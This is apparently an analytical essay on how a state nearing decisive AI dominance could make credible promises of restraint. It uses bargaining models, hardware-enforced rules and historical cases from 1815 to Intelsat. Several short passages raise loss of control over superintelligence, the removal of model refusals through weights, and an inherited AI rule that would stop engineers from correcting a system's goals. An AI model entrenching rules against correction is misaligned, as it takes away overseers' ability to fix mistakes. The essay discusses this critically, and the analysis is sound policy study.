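Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause the kind of preventive war that Fearon described. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war is *p* this year and *p* + *Δ* from next year on, and that war destroys a fraction *d* of the income the two countries are disputing. If the rival attacks now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) of each year's income. If it waits, it has to give the leader as much as the leader could get by fighting, which is (*p* + *Δ*)(1 − *d*), and it keeps the rest. When both countries care about the distant future, the rival does better by attacking if

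*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*

The left side is the power the rival loses by waiting, and the right side is what the two countries save by not fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of the income, the rival keeps the peace when the leader's chances of winning are set to rise from 50 to 70 percent, but attacks when they are set to rise to 80. If AI would raise the leader's chances from 50 to 100 percent, the rival attacks unless war would destroy at least a third of the income.

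The formula may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that a later war would do as much damage as one today. The prospect of that damage gives the strong leader a reason to make concessions to avoid war. A power with a decisive strategic advantage might win without destroying much, and would then have no reason to leave its rival anything. In that case the rival would do better to attack now, even if the war ruined most of what it hoped to save.

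Powell also describes how the cost of deterring an enemy can lead to war even without a shift in power. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into war or "some form of dictatorial government". A country that fell behind in AI could face similar costs for hiding and replacing its missiles. It would therefore gain more from a promise that let it spend less on its defences than from one whose breach it still had to guard against.

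### Giving up strength in advance

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state doesn't agree to rise less. In his model, two states divide both a territory and the military resources that determine who would win a war. They never fight, however large the expected shift, because the rising state can hand over enough of its future strength to make its promise believable. He cites real cases, such as the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. He also cites the French prime minister René Viviani's order on 30 July 1914 to withdraw troops 10 kilometres from the German border, which failed to prevent war between the two countries within days.

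The basic version of the model assumes that military resources are useful only for war. Chadefaux later relaxes this assumption, and lists the resources' other uses among the problems that can make such bargains not worthwhile. AI is a clear example, because a leader might use the same data centres to design a new weapon, cure diseases and run much of the economy. Giving up its AI would mean losing the civilian benefits too, so the leader would much prefer to keep the AI and renounce one use of it.

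Openness alone would not be enough either. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an article he wrote with Alexandre Debs, in which they argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a country's own military investments. They argue that if rivals could see those investments perfectly, they would threaten war in time and the country would never make them. By the same logic, a fully visible AI project would be safe from attack mainly because its owner would have abandoned it. A country that wants both the lead and peace has to find a promise that its rivals will believe, and make it while they can still attack. Even a future dominant power therefore has a selfish reason to bind itself.

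### A leader with a hidden motive

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game between state A, which is about to become dominant, and state B, its adversary. A stands for the United States. The game has four steps:

1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds.
2. A chooses how large a commitment to make.
3. B sees the commitment and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c* and end the game.
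4. If B holds back, A becomes dominant and decides whether to overrun B.

If B is overrun, it loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from overrunning B, while a restrained A gains nothing. If neither side attacks, both get 0. In an invented example, each side loses 10 in a war, B loses 100 if overrun, and an aggressive A gains 50 from overrunning B.

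A could try to prove its good intentions by spending money up front. Suppose B would accept spending of 8 as proof of restraint but would attack if A spent nothing.

| | A spends 8 and B holds back | A spends nothing and B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrained A** | −8 | −10 |
| **Aggressive A** | 42 | −10 |

Both kinds of leader would spend the money, so B would learn nothing from it. A restrained leader would pay at most 10 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would also get to overrun B. Raising the price doesn't help, since any price that deters the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one. Spending can be informative when a country makes a threat, because a government that cares little about a dispute won't pay to mobilise its troops. But when a country promises restraint, the least trustworthy leader has the most to gain from being believed.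 Regular payments in later years fail for the same reason if A owes them no matter what it does.

A penalty that A suffers only if it breaks its promise works better. An aggressive A gains 50 by overrunning B and 0 by leaving it alone. If the penalty is 60, overrunning B would leave A with −10, so it keeps its promise. If the penalty is only 40, A breaks its promise and comes out 10 ahead. The penalty therefore has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Both kinds of leader would then accept it, since accepting it prevents a war. B would still not know which kind it faced, but it would not need to know, because either kind would keep the promise.

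In one variant, A's response to the penalty does reveal its type. An aggressive leader might fear that if it left its advantage unused, B would catch up and become a threat. Suppose it regards this as a loss of 20, and the penalty is 70. If it accepts the penalty, it loses 20 whether or not it overruns B, so it would rather refuse and fight now, which would lose it only 10. A restrained leader doesn't have this fear, so it accepts. B could then trust a leader that accepted, but would go to war with one that refused.

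All these results assume that somebody can still penalize A after it has become dominant. The model treats the penalty as certain, but a real leader would consider how likely it was. With one chance in five, a penalty of 60 has an expected value of only 12, and it would take a penalty of 250 to deter a gain of 50. Damage to a country's reputation is an especially weak penalty here, since a dominant power no longer needs other governments to trust it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Some deterrent would remain, since a leader might rather be admired for the country's prosperity than rule as a tyrant, but Patell and Guest don't think it would be enough on its own.

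### A change of heart

A restrained leader may also not stay restrained. Governments change, and people who have never held overwhelming power can't be sure what they would do with it. Let *p* now stand for the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive before it becomes dominant and then overruns B. If B holds back, its expected loss is *pV*<sub>B</sub>. If it attacks, it loses *c*. So B holds back only if *pV*<sub>B</sub> is no larger than *c*, or

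*p* ≤ *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose B would lose 10 by going to war now and 100 by being overrun later. B can then tolerate up to a 10 percent chance that the leader will change its mind and overrun it. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 5, so B waits. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected loss is 20, so B attacks even though it knows the leader is sincere now.

Small risks add up over time. If each change of government in A had a 5 percent chance of bringing an aggressive leader to power, the total risk would be just under 10 percent after two changes and about 14 percent after three. B could reasonably wait if it expected to catch up before the third change. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a promise of restraint only needs to last until the strategic situation changes.

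This condition, which they present as a reason that a penalty can fail, applies only to penalties that are too small. By their earlier result, even an aggressive leader keeps its promise if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from breaking it. A change of heart is dangerous when the promise depends on the leader's good character, or when a new leader would gain more from domination than the negotiators allowed for.

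### What the rival doubts

So far B has been certain that A will become dominant. Patell and Guest think a real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage was technically possible, whether the United States was on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other countries. The chance that B is overrun is the product of the probabilities of these three conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones hold. The table uses invented probabilities and the same costs of 10 and 100.

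| B's view | Dominance is possible | The US achieves it | The US uses it against B | B's expected loss | Highest chance of hostile use B would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of US dominance | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40 | 10% |
| Some doubt | 50% | 60% | 40% | 12 | 33% |
| More doubt | 50% | 40% | 40% | 8 | 50% |

In the first row, the United States has to lower B's estimate of hostile use from 40 percent to 10 percent, which might take a very strong guarantee. In the second row, it only has to lower the estimate to 33 percent, which a few public commitments and steady diplomacy might do, and in the third row it doesn't have to do anything.

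A promise can also reduce B's doubts that dominance is possible. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for secret AI-derived weapons could be taken as a sign that such weapons were coming. Suppose an announcement changed B's estimates in the second row, lowering the chance of hostile use to 35 percent but raising the chance that dominance was possible to 70 percent. B's expected loss would rise from 12 to almost 15. And if the United States pulled ahead, B would become more confident about the first two conditions just when it had the least time to act. Modest reassurances seem most useful early, before anyone knows how the race will turn out.

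### Penalties that could outlast the leader's rise

Patell and Guest look for penalties that a dominant power would still fear. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the dominant power forfeits if it breaks its promise. If the third party had to return the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive power could wait until then and attack the next day. AI chips avoid this problem because their owner can use them remotely, so they never need to be returned. The United States could permanently keep many chips in a country over which it had little control, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

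It is hard to arrange a deposit worth at least as much as domination. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Even half of the leader's chips might not be enough, because if the leader could double its stock every year, losing half would set it back by only one year. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government tempted by world domination seems unlikely to give it up to keep such artefacts.

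A dominant power might also take its chips back by force. It would have to attack the host at the same time as the victim, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the other attack. That holds only if the host is willing to provoke a dominant power on another country's behalf.

Automatic degradation, in which a country's own assets shut down if it breaks its promise, takes that decision away from the host. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts the power to vital military data centres when sensors detect an American first strike. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A similar override for automatic degradation would protect against false alarms, but it would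 also be an obvious thing for a dominant power to try to control. An adversary would also have a reason to forge evidence of an American attack, since that could disable American data centres.

The punishment also comes too late if the first strike has already succeeded. A leader that had disarmed everyone else could spend years rebuilding its data centres without facing a threat. Both penalties would deter a leader more if it needed the assets to win than if it only wanted them afterwards.

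### Weapons and AI systems that refuse to attack

The leader could try to make an attack impossible instead of punishing one. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", which are weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The idea comes from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The locks that prevent officers from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation are a partial precedent, but they restrain individuals and leave the government free to attack.

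Active shields would have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, because otherwise it could attack with the rest. They would also have to be hard to fool. A government that wanted to start a war could feed its shields false evidence that it was under attack, and an enemy could try to hide a real attack so that they stayed locked. A rule about location is easier to check. Patell and Guest imagine an intercontinental missile that disables itself on entering an adversary's airspace, but that missile couldn't retaliate either, so its owner would lose a deterrent as well as a means of attack. Even imperfect shields would be useful if they made a first strike likely to fail, because a rival would then have less reason to fear one.

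The AI systems could also refuse to help. Developers already write model specifications, which describe how a system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Patell and Guest propose adding to these specifications respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. This would be fairly cheap and could start soon. However, training doesn't reliably produce the intended behaviour, and anyone with the model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. The rival would need proof that nobody had removed them, and that no secret system existed without the rule.

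A system that obeyed the rule perfectly could still endanger others, because ordinary research in physics or materials might lead to a weapon that soldiers could use without any AI's help. To prevent this, the rule would have to exclude much useful science. For the near future, the proposal is better understood as a signal of what the government currently intends.

Laws could strengthen that signal by requiring the president to consult Congress before an attack. But existing ideas about war may not cover AI weapons. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. A first strike by machines might involve no soldiers and end the same day. Congress could draft a better law, but it could also repeal that law without the rival's consent.

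### Rules built into chips

Hardware could give the rival a say in whether the rules change. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure processor to each powerful AI chip. The processor would check what the chip was doing and could block calculations that broke an agreed set of rules. A casing would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. The processor would accept new rules only if all the participating countries, or a large majority of them, had cryptographically signed the update. If every country had to sign, the leader couldn't release itself from the rules without the rival's consent.

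It could still leave by making ordinary chips, but this would take time, giving the others a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no country could make advanced chips alone. Two blocs that didn't trust each other might each supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed.

Inspectors would also have to test chips as they left the factory. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching an attacker who had slipped in 1,000 compromised chips. But a thief might need only one compromised chip to copy a powerful model out of the system, and the same test would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it. The scheme is therefore better at preventing a country from secretly diverting a large part of its computing power than at preventing the theft of a single model.

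Aarne and Petrie distinguish two guarantees that the rules could provide. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead but forbid it to threaten others, for example by developing technology that undermined their nuclear deterrents. Governments could already list some of these technologies, including advanced missile defences. Others don't exist yet, and inspectors might have to monitor all of the leader's research to rule them out. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop the leader from getting far ahead. Countries could limit the computing power used in training, share their best models, or give each bloc a veto over new ones.

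The leader would much prefer guaranteeing other countries' sovereignty to accepting a balance of power, because it could keep most of its advantage. Countries that are behind have reason to insist on a balance while they still have influence. If an unforeseen weapon appeared ten years into a sovereignty guarantee, they would have to object when they were economically and technologically much weaker. A balance also avoids the main problem with promises of restraint, since the leader never becomes strong enough to ignore the penalty for breaking them. But it would require the leader to give up most of what it was racing for.

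None of this hardware is ready. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it might take several years to develop, which is a long time for a rival worried about a six-month lead.

### Agreeing not to build superintelligence

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the great powers should avoid the race altogether. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A country racing to build it could avoid a serious risk of great-power war only if its rivals failed to see the importance of superintelligence, if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win the race. The first contradicts the usual reason for racing, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third requires a dangerously close race. They don't consider a fourth way to avoid this risk, which is a credible promise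 of restraint.

Their other two objections would apply even if the rival believed the promise. The race might end with nobody in control of the AI, which wouldn't be bound by a government's promise. Or the few people who controlled the AI might use it to seize power at home, leaving the rival to deal with rulers who had never promised it anything. This would be an extreme version of the change of heart in Patell and Guest's model.

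Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think neither side would want to build superintelligence if it believed the other would hold back. They use the following payoffs, with country A's listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by holding back if the other does. Holding back also doesn't require much trust. If *q* is the chance that B holds back, A expects 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better once *q* exceeds one in nine. Inspections that made cheating fairly easy to detect could provide enough trust.

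That result depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, A would need to be at least 50 percent sure that B would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman show how a government might reach the opposite conclusion. If it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China would build one if it didn't, with results it considered equally bad, it would build. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that won the race, and governments that expect to control it may not accept Katzke and Futerman's payoffs.

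### Whether a rival would attack

A leader has less reason to bind itself if nobody is going to attack it. Researchers disagree widely about how likely an attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think preventive conflict most likely. They put Zachary Burdette and three co-authors, who wrote the 2025 article *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, at the other extreme.

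Rendall and colleagues, drawing partly on another paper by Burdette, give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Policymakers may also be becoming less dismissive of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although they see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence.

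The historical evidence is suggestive but old. Chadefaux quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but none of those powers had nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a more recent war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to military force, though the players faced no real consequences.

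Patell and Guest's condition helps explain why experts can disagree so much. If a preventive war would probably turn nuclear and B would lose 80 out of a possible 100, B would tolerate any chance of being overrun below 80 percent. If B thought it could stop the leader with a cyberattack and lose only 2, it would tolerate no more than a 2 percent chance. So a full-scale preventive war between nuclear powers seems unlikely unless one of them is almost sure of its own destruction, while sabotage could be tempting even when the danger is small. But a government may begin a limited attack in the mistaken belief that it will stay limited.

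Fear of sabotage might persuade a leading power to add a line about sovereignty to its AI systems or to keep some chips abroad, but it would probably not persuade a government to give up control of its army. Patell and Guest say that the United States seems very unlikely to accept their stronger mechanisms today, and that it is far from obvious that it should.

### Making the wrong principles permanent

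The stronger mechanisms must also keep working when one AI system replaces another. Patell and Guest discuss a rule that each system would pass on by refusing to help build any successor that lacked it. They expect this to be extremely difficult to achieve. The rule would also prevent engineers from changing an AI system's goals after discovering a mistake, and many researchers consider the ability to make such changes essential for safety.

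Patell and Guest warn that anyone who could use this technology to preserve respect for sovereignty could also use it to preserve malicious or badly chosen principles. A government that could stop all future AI systems from helping to invade its neighbours could use the same method to stop them from ever helping its political opponents. If reliable promises were possible, adversaries could also demand them. Patell and Guest want researchers to look for mechanisms that work only for reasonable commitments, such as respecting sovereignty. Even that principle could do harm if nobody could suspend it, because AI systems that could never help violate a country's sovereignty could not help stop its government from massacring its own people.

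## What past dominant states promised, imposed and kept

Several states have been far ahead of all others after a major war or at the start of a new technology, and had to decide what to promise them. They kept some of those promises for decades and dropped others within two years.

### Ikenberry's bargain

Ikenberry, in *After Victory* (2001), argues that a state that wins a great war gains a windfall of power and has three choices. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to turn its temporary position into an order they will accept. Weaker states fear the first two. To win their acceptance, the leader joins institutions that limit how it can use its strength, and in return they accept rules that favour it. The leader hopes these rules will still favour it after its power has peaked.

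In an invented example of this bargain, a victorious state could take 80 a year from the others while it dominated them, and 30 a year once they had caught up. If it accepted limits, it would get 60 a year throughout. Over forty years, it would get 2,400 with the limits, but only 1,700 from ten years of domination followed by thirty of equality, so it should accept them. If it expected to dominate for more than 24 of the forty years, it would do better without the limits. It would also lose by accepting them if the others dropped the rules as soon as it weakened, so the rules have to bind both sides.

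Ikenberry expects stronger institutions when the gap in power is large, because the leader is better able to give up short-term gains and the weaker states are more anxious for protection. He also expects stronger institutions among democracies, since foreign governments can watch a democracy's debates and make their case to its politicians.

Different aims may explain why Ikenberry's claim about the gap in power seems to contradict Meng's finding that African rulers who began strong accepted fewer constraints. Those rulers mainly wanted to stay in office and could do so without much help, whereas Ikenberry's victors wanted an order that would outlast their lead. If Ikenberry and Meng are both right, a large lead encourages restraint only when whoever holds it expects to lose it.

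### 1815, 1919 and 1945

Britain, the leading power after the defeat of Napoleon, tried to commit the other great powers to regular consultation. The powers also discussed a general guarantee of one another's security. Ikenberry argues that the guarantee failed because governments that answered to nobody could not make binding promises. His main example is Tsar Alexander I, whose foreign policy was so personal and eccentric that the reliability of Russia's promises depended on his mood.

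In 1919 most of the victors were democracies, and President Woodrow Wilson proposed a much more ambitious institution, the League of Nations. The US Senate rejected the peace treaty, and the United States never joined the League. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach, and blames its failure on Wilson's stubbornness and missed opportunities.

France also lost a promise of military protection. It had dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany after Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, promised to defend France against an unprovoked German attack. The British promise would take effect only if the American one did. The Senate never voted on the American promise, so both lapsed. France had made its concession before its allies' promises were binding, and it could not take the concession back.

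*Pushing Restraint*, the National Interest's review of the book, questions how dominant the United States was in 1919, since it demobilised most of its army almost overnight. By 1945 its lead was much larger. Over the next few years it helped set up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and NATO, and formed an alliance with Japan. Ikenberry argues that no state had ever emerged so dominant from so large a war or built so many institutions afterwards. He acknowledges that the United States tried to bind other countries while leaving itself as free as it could.

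The United States kept much of its freedom under the treaties it signed. It has a veto in the UN Security Council. If someone attacks a NATO member, each ally must take the action "it deems necessary", and since 1969 any member has been able to leave with a year's notice. The United States also promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. By 1971 it had far too little gold to cover the dollars held abroad, and President Nixon stopped the exchange without consulting the IMF's other members, who had no way to make him resume it.

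Ikenberry's choice of cases also limits what we can learn from the comparison. Roland (2003) notes in a review that the book concentrates on non-predatory modern states. That leaves out Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany, which each dominated most of Europe for a few years and accepted no comparable limits. A future AI leader might resemble either group.

### Do institutions restrain the strong?

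In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praises Ikenberry's account of why victors use institutions but doubts that those institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. His doubt resembles Hobbes's objection that whoever can cancel a rule is not bound by it.

Fear of the Soviet Union could also explain why America's allies stayed close to the United States after 1945. Ikenberry accepts that the Cold War makes the effect of institutions hard to isolate, so he relies heavily on the 1990s. Many balance-of-power theorists expected NATO to decay once the Soviet threat had gone, and Germany and Japan to start competing with the United States. Neither happened in the following decade. But Ikenberry reports that some of his opponents explained this by saying the United States had become too strong for anyone to oppose, and the calm of the 1990s fits their explanation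 as well as his.

Ikenberry argues that institutions are more than paper because they become harder to replace over time. Officials, companies and armed forces build their routines around an institution, and each year of cooperation makes the alternatives less attractive. In Patell and Guest's terms, this raises *m*, the cost of breaking the promise. Jervis, Nau and Schweller continued the argument in an exchange of letters. One letter proposes habit as a further mechanism but concedes that habit is weak when a state's vital interests are at stake. A decisive advantage in AI would surely count as a vital interest.

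*Reflections on After Victory*, a later essay by Ikenberry, reconsiders the theory in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls a "radical assault" on the postwar order by President Trump's first administration. Trump's second term is a harder test of the theory. In January 2025 he began withdrawing the United States from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in February he ordered a review of US membership of all international organisations and treaties. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the country to leave 66 organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The list includes the UN climate convention, the International Law Commission and the UN's register of conventional arms. For the UN bodies,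 withdrawal means ending American participation or funding as far as the law permits.

The White House said in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that these organizations no longer serve American interests and work against the country's security, prosperity or sovereignty. John Ikenberry sees the administration's policy as a deliberate attempt to dismantle the liberal international order. In the Asia Experts Forum's interview *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, he says that a collapse has become more likely, and cites Secretary of State Marco Rubio's statement that other countries were using the old order against the United States.

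The withdrawals support Schweller's view that institutions cannot hold a leading state that wants to leave, since no other member could stop them. But many of the 66 bodies are minor, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, and the United States loses little by leaving them. The list does not include NATO, the IMF, the World Bank or the UN itself. That pattern is consistent with Ikenberry's theory, because the United States would lose the most by leaving those institutions. In 2023 Congress also barred presidents from leaving NATO without its approval or that of two thirds of the Senate, but the decision still rests with the US government.

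Glaser (2019) objects instead that the idea of a liberal international order concerns relations among its members and neglects their relations with everyone else. The United States accepted limits mainly with allies that depended on it, but its attempt to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb failed.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes it as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. The plan built on a report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who expected other countries to learn to make bombs before long, so the United States was offering to give up a monopoly it expected to lose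 anyway.

Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium mines to plants that produced material for bombs. It would proceed roughly as follows:

1. All countries would accept the authority and a system of penalties that no great power could veto.
2. The authority would survey uranium deposits and take control of mines and plants, including those in the Soviet Union.
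3. The United States would share its knowledge in stages as the controls came into operation.
4. Once the controls were working, it would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, wanted disarmament to come before international controls. It proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce other countries.

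Each plan's order of steps would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while American bombs still existed, and the United States might then have found reasons to delay destroying them. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Smaller stages might have reduced the risk, but some steps were irreversible, such as the Soviet Union revealing where its mines were or the United States sharing information about making bombs.

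The two sides also disagreed about the veto. Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, and in 1946 the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN. The Soviet Union regarded its veto as protection and refused to give it up. Even without the veto, enforcement might not have been much more credible, because punishing a great power could have meant war.

The Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. Neither country paused its work on nuclear weapons during the talks. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and the Soviet Union continued a crash programme that led to its first successful test in August 1949.

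Historians disagree about how sincere either side was, but even two sincere governments would have had no way to ensure that the United States performed the last step. An AI enforcer is meant to solve this problem, but the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to build it together, and they could not even agree on who would inspect mines.

### The atomic promises to Britain

Britain had a stronger claim on American cooperation because it had helped to build the bomb. British scientists had concluded by 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and many of them later worked on the American project. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information about it. Churchill also let the American president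 decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill went further. At Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, they signed a short memorandum stating that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", so on paper neither country could end it alone.

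The memorandum was secret, and few American officials knew about it. Roosevelt died seven months later. When the British raised it, the Americans could not find their copy, which someone had filed among papers on naval affairs. President Truman promised "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945, but his government soon interpreted the promise narrowly.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which barred the government from sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime promises. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it if it had seen the Quebec Agreement. Britain had made that agreement with a president, but in practice Congress had the power to release the United States from it, and did so by passing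 the act.

Britain still had some leverage, because it shared control of uranium from the Belgian Congo and the United States needed more of it. In January 1948 Britain gave up much of that leverage by agreeing to let the United States have most of the ore. It also gave up its right to be consulted before Americans used the bomb. In return it got technical information in a few limited areas.

The British government secretly decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress amended the act to permit much closer cooperation with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on atomic weapons, a condition that only Britain met. The two governments signed a new agreement the next day. They had to keep renewing its provisions on transfers of nuclear material and equipment until 2024, when they removed the expiry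 date.

Besides British success, the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, contributed to the change. After the launch in October 1957, many Americans saw more value in pooling research with an ally. Still, Britain regained American help only after showing that it could manage without it. Davidson's middle powers could end up in Britain's position if they help an American AI project before their reward is secure.

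### Intelsat

Communications satellites are the clearest case of a technological leader agreeing to give up control and then doing so. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the technology and money in the early 1960s to build a global satellite system by itself. It chose to work with other countries because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in the developing world. It also needed other governments' permission for ground stations.

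America's allies had more influence on the form of the project. Pelton worked for Comsat, the company that represented the United States and managed the system. In *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, Pelton (2025) recalls that American officials first considered separate agreements with individual countries. The European countries formed a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. Forethought notes that the Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system but knew they lacked the technology.

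Intelsat began in 1964 under temporary terms. The treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (published by the UK Foreign Office in 1966), gave the United States 61 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. Countries that joined later could have at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore not fall below about 50.6 percent (61 times 0.83), so the United States could block any decision.

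The United States, however, could not take the most important decisions without the support of other members holding at least 12.5 percent of the votes. On some questions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after sixty days. Britain's 8.4 percent was just too little, but Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5. The Europeans could delay the United States on these questions but could not block it indefinitely.

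The treaty required a conference on permanent terms in 1969, with the aim of bringing them into force by January 1970. But it kept the temporary terms in force until the new ones replaced them, so the United States would have kept its majority if the talks had failed. The talks lasted until May 1971. The United Nations Treaty Series' text of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981) records that the permanent terms came into force on 12 February 1973, more than three years late. Bringing them into force required two thirds of the member states to join, including states that held two thirds of the shares, so the United States could have prevented it.

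The United States accepted a 40 percent cap on its vote in the international satellite system, and Comsat gave up managing the system by 1979. The American share continued to fall as other countries used the system more. By 1996 it was 19 percent, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

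According to Forethought, the Europeans wanted to negotiate the permanent terms later because everyone expected the United States' technological lead to shrink, which would leave them in a stronger position. The United States agreed to this because it cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. It wanted satellites that stayed above one point on the equator, because they would suit ground stations in poor countries better than the system AT&T was planning. By 1969 it had these satellites, and they covered every inhabited continent.

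The United States also gave up little by keeping the promise. A smaller vote in a satellite company didn't threaten American security, and the armed forces had separate systems. Any member could leave with three months' notice, so the United States might have lost partners if it had refused to negotiate. Intelsat is good evidence that a leader will honour an agreement to share control when *V*, the gain from breaking it, is small. It is much weaker evidence of what a leader would do if it could gain half of the future by breaking its word.

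The commitment to a single global system was less durable. In the 1980s several companies applied to launch competing satellites, and the Reagan administration supported them on condition that the satellites carried only private business traffic. Pelton explains that this limit was easy to evade, because a company could pass public telephone calls through its office exchange. Fibre-optic cables then took much of Intelsat's business, and its members sold the organization to private investors in 2001.

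### Which peace settlements last

A handful of cases is too few to show whether settlements that winners impose generally last longer than negotiated ones. Political scientists have tried to answer that question by counting how often wars resume.

Roy Licklider's 1995 study covered 91 civil wars between 1945 and 1993. Among those that had ended, fighting resumed after about 15 percent of military victories and 50 percent of negotiated settlements. The second figure comes from only about fourteen settlements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 77 percent. The contrast was clearest in wars over ethnic or religious identity, where the rates were about 21 and 67 percent. Licklider was testing the political scientist Harrison Wagner's argument that a negotiated peace leaves both sides with organisations that can go back to war, whereas a victory destroys the loser's. But Licklider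 also found that in identity wars, genocide was more likely after victories than negotiated settlements.

Monica Duffy Toft found a similar result in 2010 for civil wars from 1940 to 2002. Peace broke down about twice as often after negotiated settlements as after victories, and rebel victories produced the most lasting peace.

The evidence from wars between states is more mixed. In 1999 Suzanne Werner examined how long peace lasted between former enemies after wars since 1816. Peace was more likely to fail when the balance of power shifted, because the side that gained strength then had reason to demand better terms. It lasted longer where the winner had imposed a new government on the loser.

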